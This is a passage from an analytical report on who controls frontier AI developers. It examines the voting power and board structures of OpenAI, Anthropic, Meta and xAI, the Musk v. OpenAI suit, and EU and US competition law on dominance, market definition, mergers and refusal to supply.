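| A and B | 97% | A and B |
| A and C | 52% | A and C |
| B and C | 51% | B and C |
| A, B and C | 100% | None |

Each holder is critical twice, out of six times in all, so each has an index of one-third. C has as much voting power as A, with a sixteenth of the shares. But if the charter required a two-thirds majority, only combinations that include both A and B would win, and C would have no power.

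Banzhaf published his method in 1965, using the county board of Nassau County, New York, as an example. The town of North Hempstead had 21 of the board's 115 votes but no power, because any two of the three largest members had a majority and no side could win without two of those three. Under another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, holders join one at a time, and each holder's score is the share of all possible orders in which its votes turn a losing combination into a winning one. This index also gives A, B and C a third each. The two measures can differ. With holdings of 50%, 49% and 1%, the largest holder scores 60% on the Banzhaf index and 67% on the Shapley–Shubik index.

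These indices show why a fixed floor can miss a powerful shareholder. Suppose one investor holds 30% of a company and seventy others hold 1% each. If every combination of votes for and against is equally likely, the large investor's vote decides the outcome more than 99% of the time, even though a 30% stake is below Delaware's floor. In practice, the large investor would have less power if the small investors all followed the same adviser, and more if they didn't vote. The indices also leave out contracts and executive authority, and they measure only power over matters that come to a vote.

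### OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls OpenAI Group, which builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. When OpenAI took this form in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

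The Foundation is a controlling stockholder of OpenAI Group under Delaware's definition because it has the right to appoint all of the company's directors and remove them at any time. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's, but it is below the one-third minimum and gives Microsoft no such right.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, let the restructuring proceed after OpenAI made commitments to them. Delaware's attorney general set these out in a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify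 the attorneys general before it significantly changes its governance.

Altman and his managers can order or delay the release of a model such as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Group's board can overrule them, and the committee can stop the release. The board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace the board.

The structure's main weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Directors who approved a risky release at the company would be judging their own decision at the Foundation. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who had the right to attend the company's board meetings but not to vote.

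The commitments may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

#### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its original mission through the courts. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of "stealing a charity" by building a for-profit business. Microsoft was also a defendant. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. If the court had granted all this, it would have changed who decides on OpenAI's releases.

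After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury of nine found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the case set no standard for what a developer bound by a mission may do.

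IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that the ruling left OpenAI's structure in place. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In July, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described an appeal in a separate lawsuit, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

Musk was an awkward representative for the public because he owned a competing developer and had tried to gain control of OpenAI himself. In early 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla. His complaint could be right whatever his motives. But if the people able to sue over a charity's mission are mostly its founders and donors, their disputes will determine which questions reach a court, unless an attorney general steps in.

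### Anthropic

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, sold shares to the public in November 2026. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Neither share has any claim on profits. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to elect the other three.

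Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9% of the general vote. Their Banzhaf index is zero because the founders' votes alone are enough to pass or defeat any ordinary proposal. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

Delaware's definition seems to fit both the trust, which chooses most of the directors, and the founders' company, which has a majority of the general vote. The test may therefore identify two controllers rather than one, with power over different things.

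The seven founders have one vote each on how to use their share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. One founder's vote is decisive when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes, or 31%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has no more voting power here than any other founder, though he has far more authority over the company's work. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If one founder left and the other six split three to three, public investors would therefore decide the matter.

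#### The trust's power over releases

Anthropic's executives and staff decide how to train, price and release its Claude models, under the board's supervision. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), and they cannot dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They could stop a release or remove Amodei only through the four directors they elect, whose votes would be enough to do either. The trustees would have to persuade those directors or replace them with people who would vote that way.

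One of the directors elected by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could have decided an evenly divided vote on a release, but probably could not have used the tie-break to keep his own job. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

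The earlier charter also required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice would have given the trustees time to act through their directors. But an ordinary release, in which customers use Claude without receiving its weights, might not count as a transfer, and internal deployment almost certainly would not.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to Reuters' account in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their board seats.

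#### Power over the trust

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October 2026, four of the five positions were filled. The trustees included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), people who had worked on the trust's design defended this power as a protection for shareholders and explained that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, after the sale, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which let them vote on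 a few matters. This gives them some formal power, whereas OpenAI's staff influenced their board by threatening to leave.

The seven founders lose their share if the number of them still at the company stays below three for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. The trust's share does not expire, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

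Suppliers and lenders can limit what a developer's trustees and directors do. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026. Even a trustee who owns no shares or a director who doesn't fear investors would have to consider whether a long delay in deployment would leave the company unable to pay its bills. Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that they have pressured Anthropic.

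### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through Class B shares, which have ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. He has less than 15% of the shares but around 60% of the votes. Because he has a majority of the votes, his Banzhaf index is 100%. As chairman and chief executive, he can order, delay or stop the release of a Meta model. The board could vote to dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to replace the board. No foundation or trust has a separate right to choose Meta's directors.

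xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX. A parent company can replace the management of a subsidiary it owns, so control of xAI depends on control of SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive. In filings with the US communications regulator before the merger, SpaceX put his share of its votes at more than three-quarters. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's definition does not apply to it, although a holding of that size would easily qualify.

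xAI once had a public mission in its legal form too. Musk set it up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a status similar to OpenAI Group's and Anthropic's, and the company gave this up the following year. An owner who controls a company can usually drop its mission unless someone else has the power to refuse.

| Developer | Who can order or delay a release | Who else can stop it | Who can remove the chief executive |
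|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman and his managers | The company's board; the Foundation's safety committee | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Amodei and his managers | The board, most of which the trust elects | The board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, in form | The board, in form, but Zuckerberg can replace it |
| xAI | Musk and xAI's managers | SpaceX's board, in form | For xAI, SpaceX; for SpaceX, its board, which Musk's votes can replace |

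### Shareholders, missions and outsiders

These tests identify decision-makers more precisely than merger law does. But company law reserves most of the means of challenging them for shareholders, who may be content with the people in charge. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The comparison does not prove that founder control caused the difference. Even if it did, high returns for Meta's investors would not help a hospital that had lost access to a model.

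Good governance does not reduce a developer's leverage. If a board with no conflict of interest studied the matter and voted to withdraw a model that most hospitals use, a court would almost certainly not overturn the decision, and the hospitals would have to rely on their contracts.

A public benefit corporation offers outsiders little more in court. Its directors must consider the interests of the people its conduct affects, but Delaware law gives those people no right to sue if the directors weigh those interests badly. Only shareholders can sue, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A hospital affected by the company's conduct could in theory sue if it bought that many shares.

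Defenders of these structures reply that a mission-bound board can represent outsiders without a lawsuit. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors do not profit from a release, and OpenAI's directors must disregard profit when they consider safety. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or give up opportunities to serve its public purpose. A board that answered only to shareholders would find such sacrifices harder to justify. Outsiders may therefore have more protection with Anthropic or OpenAI than with Meta, where they depend on Zuckerberg's judgment.

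But outsiders do not choose these representatives, cannot remove them and lack the information to judge them. In October, loops complained that neither the agreement governing Anthropic's trust nor a related voting agreement was public, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees were free to choose any director they liked. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members' experience in health, economics and national security may help them represent the public, but they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

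So far, there is limited evidence that mission-bound boards can control a developer. OpenAI's non-profit board used its power in 2023 to dismiss Altman, but lost most of its members within days. Anthropic's trust has appointed directors but is not publicly known to have stopped a release, perhaps because management anticipates the trustees' objections or because the trustees seldom object. A board that has a mission but not the final vote can also be overruled, as happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2022 Unilever, which then owned the company, sold the brand's Israeli business over the objections of an independent board set up to protect the brand's social mission, and a federal judge refused to block the sale.

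Public officials have had a clearer success. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI abandoned a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control. The attorneys general could press OpenAI because it had begun as a charity. They have no comparable leverage over Meta or xAI, and Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start.

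## Market dominance: whether competitors and customers constrain the developer

A developer whose founders control every vote may still have little leverage if its customers can easily switch to a competitor. Market power is the ability to keep prices above competitive levels at a profit, or to keep quality, choice or innovation below them. In Europe, a firm with enough market power is considered dominant. No authority is publicly known to have found a developer dominant in a market for frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time.

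### Dominance in European law

In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's highest court defined dominance as the power to act largely independently of competitors, customers and consumers, which lets a firm prevent effective competition. A year later, in *Hoffmann-La Roche*, the court held that a very large market share over a sustained period is itself evidence of dominance, unless circumstances are exceptional. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), adopted on September 3, bring together these and later rulings on Article 102, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position.

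Market power comes in degrees, but a firm either is or is not dominant in a given market at a given time. A firm can be dominant while facing some competition, and even while losing money. An AI developer that spends more on training than it earns from customers therefore cannot rely on its losses to show that competitors constrain it.

Authorities usually begin with market share. A lasting share of 50% or more is normally evidence of dominance. United Brands was dominant with a share of 40% to 45%, partly because its competitors were much smaller. The Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. Its 2024 draft guidelines had no such threshold, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026), which calls the 40% figure a "soft safe harbor".

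A firm with a market share below 40% can still be dominant if, for example, customers generally depend on it or its competitors cannot supply much more than they already do. The second condition could be important for AI because computing capacity is scarce. If a developer with a 35% share doubled its prices while its competitors' data centres were full, most of its customers would be unable to switch.

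An authority also looks at how easily other companies could enter the market or expand. The European Commission lists possible barriers, including economies of scale, scarce talent, large upfront investments and enough capital to buy up innovators. It says that large, high-quality datasets and the computing power to analyse them are crucial in AI. Entry is easier when customers use several suppliers at once. For example, a software company that sends each request to whichever model suits it can try a newcomer's model on a small part of its work. A hospital that has built its records system around one model would have to rebuild much of that system to switch to another.

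Powerful customers can also constrain a developer if they can switch quickly, help a new supplier enter the market or make the product themselves. Microsoft could credibly threaten to replace OpenAI's models with its own because it hired the people who built Inflection's, but a hospital could not make that threat credibly. Buyer power that protects only some customers may not be enough to rule out dominance, so Microsoft's buyer power would not prove that hospitals are protected from OpenAI.

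Several firms can also be dominant together if they act as one. If the leading developers all withheld the same capability, their customers would have no more choice than under a monopoly. But similar behaviour does not prove collective dominance. Without an agreement or other links between the firms, the Commission would have to show that they could settle on a common policy, check that each was following it, and deter any that broke away. It would also have to show that outside competitors and customers could not disrupt the arrangement. Developers can easily see when a competitor releases a model, but not what it does with one internally. The Commission acknowledges that cases of this kind have been rare.

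### Monopoly power in the United States

The American counterpart to dominance is monopoly power, which the Supreme Court has defined as the power to control prices or exclude competition. American courts generally expect a larger market share than European courts do. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly too little. A developer with 45% of a market could therefore be dominant in Europe without having monopoly power in the United States.

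Both American and EU law allow a company to win a market with a better product. Illegal monopolization under the Sherman Act, the main American law on monopolies, requires exclusionary conduct as well as monopoly power, and a lawful monopolist may generally charge what it likes. EU law also forbids a dominant firm from charging excessive prices or imposing unfair terms. If the only developer of an indispensable model tripled its price, a European customer might have a case, but an American customer would probably need evidence that the developer had also shut out competitors.

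### The relevant market

An authority must define the relevant market before it can measure a company's share of it. The relevant market is the set of products, and the area, within which customers can switch. To find its limits, the authority can imagine that one company controlled every product in a proposed market and work out whether that company would profit from a small but lasting price rise, usually of 5% to 10%. If the rise would be unprofitable because too many customers would switch to products outside the proposed market, the authority adds the closest substitutes and repeats the exercise.

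Suppose one company controlled every AI model designed for legal research. Its 1,000 customers each pay $100 a month and cost $20 to serve, so its monthly profit is $80,000. If it raised the price to $105, it would make $85 from each customer who stayed, and its profit would rise as long as it lost no more than 58 customers. If 100 customers would switch to general-purpose chatbots, the increase would reduce its profit, so the market has to include those chatbots.

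The result also depends on costs. If each customer cost $60 to serve, the company could lose up to 111 customers and still gain from the price rise. Losing 100 would then leave the rise profitable, so legal models would count as a market of their own. A company with low running costs relative to its prices loses a lot of profit with each customer who leaves, so the test tends to place it in a wide market.

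The starting price can also mislead. In 1956, the US Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had not monopolized cellophane, although it made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the country. The court reasoned that cellophane competed with other flexible wrapping materials and had less than 20% of that wider market. But a monopolist will raise its price until customers are about to leave. If the authority starts from that price, a further small rise will drive many away, and poor substitutes will look like good ones. Economists call this mistake the cellophane fallacy. The European Commission warns that the price test requires care if it is used at all in dominance cases.

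This problem is worse for AI because prices change quickly. If OpenAI had raised its prices by 5% just after the November cut, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have cost much less than GPT-6 Astra did in September. The right starting point is the price that competition would have produced, which nobody can observe.

Comparing prices between models is also difficult. A model with a lower price per token may cost more overall if it needs more tokens to finish the same job, or if an expert has to spend an hour correcting its answer. Many people use chatbots for free, so an authority cannot test whether they would switch after a 5% price rise. It can instead consider whether they would switch after a small drop in quality, but it then has to decide how large a drop is comparable to a 5% price rise.

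### Three possible markets for AI models

An authority could define the market as all AI models, only frontier models, or only the models that can do one critical task. The choice may decide the case. The following figures are invented to show how one developer's share could vary:

| Possible market | Total annual sales | Developer's sales | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI models | $100 billion | $20 billion | 20% |
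| Frontier models | $40 billion | $18 billion | 45% |
| Models that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | 90% |

On these figures, the developer is probably not dominant in the market for all models, might be dominant in the market for frontier models, and is almost certainly dominant in the market for the critical task if its share lasts.

The widest market definition suits customers with simple needs. Someone who wants help with a basic website can choose among many models, including open-weight ones that run on rented computers. But for a customer whose work only the strongest models can do, including weaker models would make the developer's share look smaller without adding another option.

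Nobody has a reliable way to draw the boundary of a market for frontier models, though such a market fits the ordinary idea of a race between leading developers. Programmers may consider OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol a substitute for GPT-6.2 Astra, while customers with other work may not. If an authority counts only models that match the leader, the leader will have the whole market by definition. If it sets a lower bar, it will include models that some customers would never accept. Each release can also move the boundary, so a developer could lose its place in the market without its model getting worse.

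Defining the market by a critical task comes closest to measuring leverage, because it starts from what a customer needs to do. A company that needs Astra's strongest cybersecurity features may have no good alternative except Anthropic's Mythos, if it can get access to either. But an authority would also have to consider human experts and older software as substitutes. Otherwise it could find a monopoly wherever a model was slightly better than others at some minor task. If the developer uses the capability only internally, there may be no sales to calculate a market share from.

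An authority can define the market to fit the problem it is investigating, and may define separate markets for customers with different needs. For deployment decisions, it makes sense to start with the critical task and add only the alternatives that the affected users could really adopt. This helps avoid overlooking a small group of users who have no substitute.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures how far a few firms account for a market. It is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, have the following shares:

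| Situation | A | B | C | D | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 |
| A buys D | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 |
| D's customers all move to A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 |

A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two firms' shares, here 2 × 40 × 10 = 800. In April 2026, the European Commission published draft merger guidelines that use the index to identify deals unlikely to cause trouble. According to Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU*, a deal qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

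- The combined share is below 25%.
- The combined share is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI after the deal is below 1,000.
- The HHI after the deal is between 1,000 and 2,000, and rises by less than 250.

A's purchase of D meets none of these conditions, and neither would any other merger among the four developers. But if the market also had a start-up with a 1% share, A's purchase of it would meet the second condition, with a combined share of 41% and an HHI increase of 80. The start-up might have invented the training method that would have displaced A. The Commission could still investigate the purchase, because the thresholds are only indicative.

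If D's customers moved to A because A had a better model, the market would become just as concentrated without triggering merger review. Under EU law, A would probably be dominant if it kept 50% of the market for long enough. It would then have a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, but the Commission could act only if A abused its dominance.

The HHI also doesn't measure who has the most important capability. If D had the only model that could find flaws in hospital networks, it might have more leverage over hospitals than A has, but the index would still be 3,000 and D would contribute only 100 of it.

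### Evidence of competition at the frontier

Evidence of competition among frontier developers is mixed, and the measures have different limitations. In mid-2023, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) estimated chatbots' shares from website visits and described OpenAI as the clear leader. (Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.) Website visits give looking up a recipe the same weight as designing a bridge, and they omit companies that reach a model through an API. Revenue leaves out free users. Token counts give more weight to heavy use, which may be wasteful.

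The European Commission chooses whichever measure best reflects market power in each case. It may count users when a product is free, or look at research spending or patents in industries that depend heavily on research. Research spending would be informative for AI, because a developer with few customers may be about to overtake the market leader. But a large research budget can still produce a disappointing model.

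Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" at a conference in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. When asked whether four or five major developers were enough, he declined to name a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

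Frequent releases suggest that developers fear falling behind. They are weaker evidence that customers can switch, since a hospital tied to one model gains little from a competitor's new release. Ferguson was also giving his opinion at a public event, not announcing the result of an investigation. Still, he heads an agency that would have to bring such a case, and he evidently sees no urgent problem among the developers themselves.

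He was more concerned that monopolies in chips, energy or construction might squeeze developers, or that a company might buy control of one of these inputs. Many competing model developers could all depend on the same chip supplier. Customers could switch between models, but switching would not protect them if the supplier cut off every developer at once.

Power over distribution can matter in the same way. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. The order is an interim measure, based on an initial finding that Meta had abused a dominant position. Meta's power over those rivals came from WhatsApp and its many users, so studying competition between AI models would not have revealed it.

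Falling prices are consistent with strong competition, but they do not prove it. OpenAI's 20% price cut in November may have been a response to Anthropic, or OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run its models. Even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall, because the additional sales become worthwhile. In the textbook case, a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve passes on half of the saving, while fully competitive firms pass on all of it. An authority would therefore need to know OpenAI's costs as well as its prices. It would also have to allow for training costs, because recovering them can require a developer to charge far more than it costs to run the model, even in a competitive market.

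Capability comparisons suggest that OpenAI has a close competitor in Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 was a few points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on professional work. In mid-2023, Vipra and Korinek also judged that Google's best model came close to OpenAI's GPT-4. These two comparisons don't show whether the lead changed hands in between. If the lead changes hands often, customers who can wait a few months have more bargaining power than a single benchmark suggests.

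### The natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for frontier models tends towards natural monopoly because the models are expensive to train and cheap to run. The more customers a developer has, the less each has to pay towards training.

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion a year to train and update, plus $10 a year for each customer. A single developer with 500 million customers would spend $15 billion a year, or $30 per customer. If two developers had 250 million customers each, each would spend $12.5 billion, or $50 per customer. If one developer had more customers than the other, it could undercut its rival and still make a profit.

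Vipra and Korinek add that one company can make several models more cheaply than separate companies can make one each. They also point to the advantages of being first and to shortages of data, computing power and talent. They reject a Google engineer's claim, in a memo leaked in May 2023, that Google and OpenAI had no significant barriers to protect them. They expect intense competition behind the frontier, partly because of open-source models. Their publisher, Brookings, receives donations from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but those companies would probably not welcome the paper's suggestion that leading developers be regulated somewhat like public utilities.

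A larger market can weaken the argument. With 5 billion customers in the example above, one developer would spend $12 per customer, and two developers of equal size would each spend $14 per customer. A customer might pay the extra $2 for a model that suits her better. Vipra and Korinek think the market could eventually include the entire economy, which would leave room for several developers if training costs stayed the same. But developers tend to spend more on training when they expect more revenue. If the cost of staying at the frontier grew as fast as the market, the leader would keep its advantage.

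By the autumn of 2026, four or five major developers were still competing at the frontier, including Anthropic, which had been one of OpenAI's smaller challengers in 2023. xAI, which Elon Musk founded that year, also became a major developer. These events count against the strongest version of the argument, that one developer would soon drive out the rest. They are consistent with the milder version, since Vipra and Korinek allowed for a small number of leading developers as well as a single one.

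Other events fit the paper's account better. Inflection, which the paper listed as a leading developer, lost almost all its employees to Microsoft about six months after the paper came out. One of the world's richest people backed xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Few newcomers could raise even a small part of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. Ferguson's remark about falling costs may still be right, because matching last year's best model can become cheaper while building next year's becomes more expensive.

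Vipra and Korinek also worried that developers would extend their power into the products that others build with their models. OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor raises this concern, because Cursor competes with OpenAI's Codex. Whatever OpenAI's reason was, a developer has more incentive to treat its customers badly when it competes with them.

A clearer test of the theory would be to track the leading developer's market share over several years and record why its competitors dropped out. The argument for a natural monopoly would be much stronger if they left because they could no longer afford to train a frontier model, while the leader's cost per customer kept falling. A new company reaching the frontier on a modest budget would be strong evidence against a natural monopoly.

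### The draft EU merger guidelines

If frontier AI tends towards monopoly, authorities have more reason to stop mergers that would speed it up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), published in draft on April 30, would replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008. The draft presents the preliminary views of Commission staff, and the Commission has not formally endorsed it. The Commission planned to finish the text by the end of 2026, and Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026) described the review as still under way on November 11.

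Under the European Commission's draft merger guidelines, the legal test would still be whether a merger significantly impedes effective competition, but the Commission would emphasize different evidence. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the draft gives less weight to past market shares in certain markets and more to future competition, including innovation. That suits AI, where past sales may be a poor predictor of who will have the best model next year.

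The draft describes several ways a merger could harm innovation. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), the merged company might drop or delay one of two overlapping research projects, or the merger might slow innovation across the industry. The merged company might also abandon plans to invest or expand. For example, if two developers were each building a model to design medicines, a merger could leave patients with only one such model and delay its release. Promising to continue both projects would not be enough to overcome the Commission's objection, according to Mondaq's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Control Guidelines* (2026), because the merged company might still have less reason to compete on price.

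An "innovation shield" would reassure companies that want to buy small innovative firms. In principle, the Commission would not object to a deal if, for example, the two firms' research projects overlapped but at least three independent competitors were working on comparable ones. The shield would not cover the purchase of a start-up by the largest firm in the market or by a gatekeeper (a large platform designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act). Developer A, with its 40% share, therefore could not rely on the shield when buying the start-up with 1%, even though the deal would pass the HHI threshold.

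Entrenchment means strengthening a dominant position so that competitors find it harder to challenge. A deal can have this effect even if the two companies sell different things. Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face is a possible example. If developers came to rely on a Hugging Face designed around Nvidia's chips, rival chipmakers would have more trouble winning them over. Even with jurisdiction over the deal, the Commission would need evidence that Nvidia was dominant and that the purchase would entrench its position.

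Resilience, in the draft, means the ability of the EU's internal market to keep serving customers and to withstand and recover from serious shocks. It could count for or against an AI merger. A merger of two small European developers might give hospitals a stronger alternative to American models, but if the only two suppliers of a medical model merged, one technical failure could affect every hospital that used it. Mondaq's *Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026) stresses that resilience would count only within the existing legal test, so a company could not use it to excuse a merger that harmed competition. Koenig's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* (2026) reports that the EU's top competition official promised in September to make this part of the draft clearer.

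Some critics of the draft think Europe already permits too many mergers. Barbini and Renié (2026), in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, write for the European consumer organization BEUC that mergers have, on average, reduced innovation and widened the gap between companies' prices and costs. An average across industries doesn't show whether two struggling AI developers would do better together, but it gives the Commission a reason to demand detailed evidence when companies claim that a merger will help them innovate.

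### When a short lead matters

A developer can have great leverage without becoming dominant. Suppose a developer normally has 10% of the frontier market, but for three months has the only model that can find a dangerous flaw in the software of power stations. During those months, it can decide which power companies are able to protect themselves. Its share rises to 40% and then returns to 10%. If total sales are steady, its average share for the year is 17.5%. The European Commission can choose another period but usually calculates shares over a year, and by that measure this developer would look like a minor competitor.

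Courts have good reasons to be cautious about treating short-lived success as market dominance. When Microsoft bought Skype in 2011, the two companies together had at least 80% of the narrow market for consumer video calls on Windows computers. The EU's General Court accepted that this did not prove market power, because the sector was growing fast and had short innovation cycles, so large shares might not last. If customers overpay for a few months before a competitor arrives, the harm is limited, and the prospect of a temporary advantage encourages companies to innovate. But if someone uses a powerful AI system to attack a power station during those months, the competitor's later arrival cannot undo the damage.

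A short lead could also help produce a longer one. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI research. If a model doubled the speed of its developer's research, three months of exclusive internal use would yield as much progress as six months at the old speed. The developer would gain three months on a competitor still working at that speed, perhaps before selling the model to anyone.

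Such a lead might not grow. Experiments need computing capacity, which a better model cannot quickly create, and competitors can hire researchers and learn from published results. But if the lead did keep growing, an authority that waited for the developer to hold a lasting 40% or 50% share of sales would probably notice too late. A high share also doesn't prove that a developer has power over others. A developer could for years hold 60% of the market for chatbots that write birthday cards and have almost no leverage over anyone.

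## Dependence: when users cannot do without one developer's model

If only one model can find a dangerous flaw in a power station's software, the power company depends on that model's developer, even if the developer has 10% of the market. Competition law deals with such dependence mainly through its rules on refusal to supply. A company may normally choose its customers. The exceptions concern firms that control something others cannot do without, which American lawyers call an essential facility.

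These rules mostly protect competitors. Usually, a firm asks for access because it wants to compete with the owner in another market, as an app maker might compete with a developer's own app. A power company that only wants to protect its network does not compete with the developer, so it would have more trouble using the rules, however badly it needed the model.

### The *Bronner* conditions

The leading European case concerned newspaper delivery. Oscar Bronner, who published a small Austrian daily, asked a larger publisher, Mediaprint, to deliver his paper for a reasonable fee. Mediaprint had the only nationwide home-delivery network for newspapers, and it refused. In 1998, the EU's highest court ruled that such a refusal is an abuse only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable to that firm's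 business. Mediaprint's network was not indispensable, because Bronner could sell his paper by post and in shops and kiosks.

Bronner would also have had to show that a second network would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's. Showing that his own paper sold too few copies to pay for one was not enough. A start-up that cannot afford to train a frontier model would face the same difficulty, because the court would ask whether a company as large as the developer could afford it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all trained such models.

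The European Commission considers an input indispensable if a firm needs it to enter or stay in a market and could not realistically duplicate it or get an equivalent elsewhere. A substitute normally counts even if it is less advantageous. By that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably not indispensable for most professional work, because Claude Fable 5.2 can substitute for it despite scoring a few points lower.

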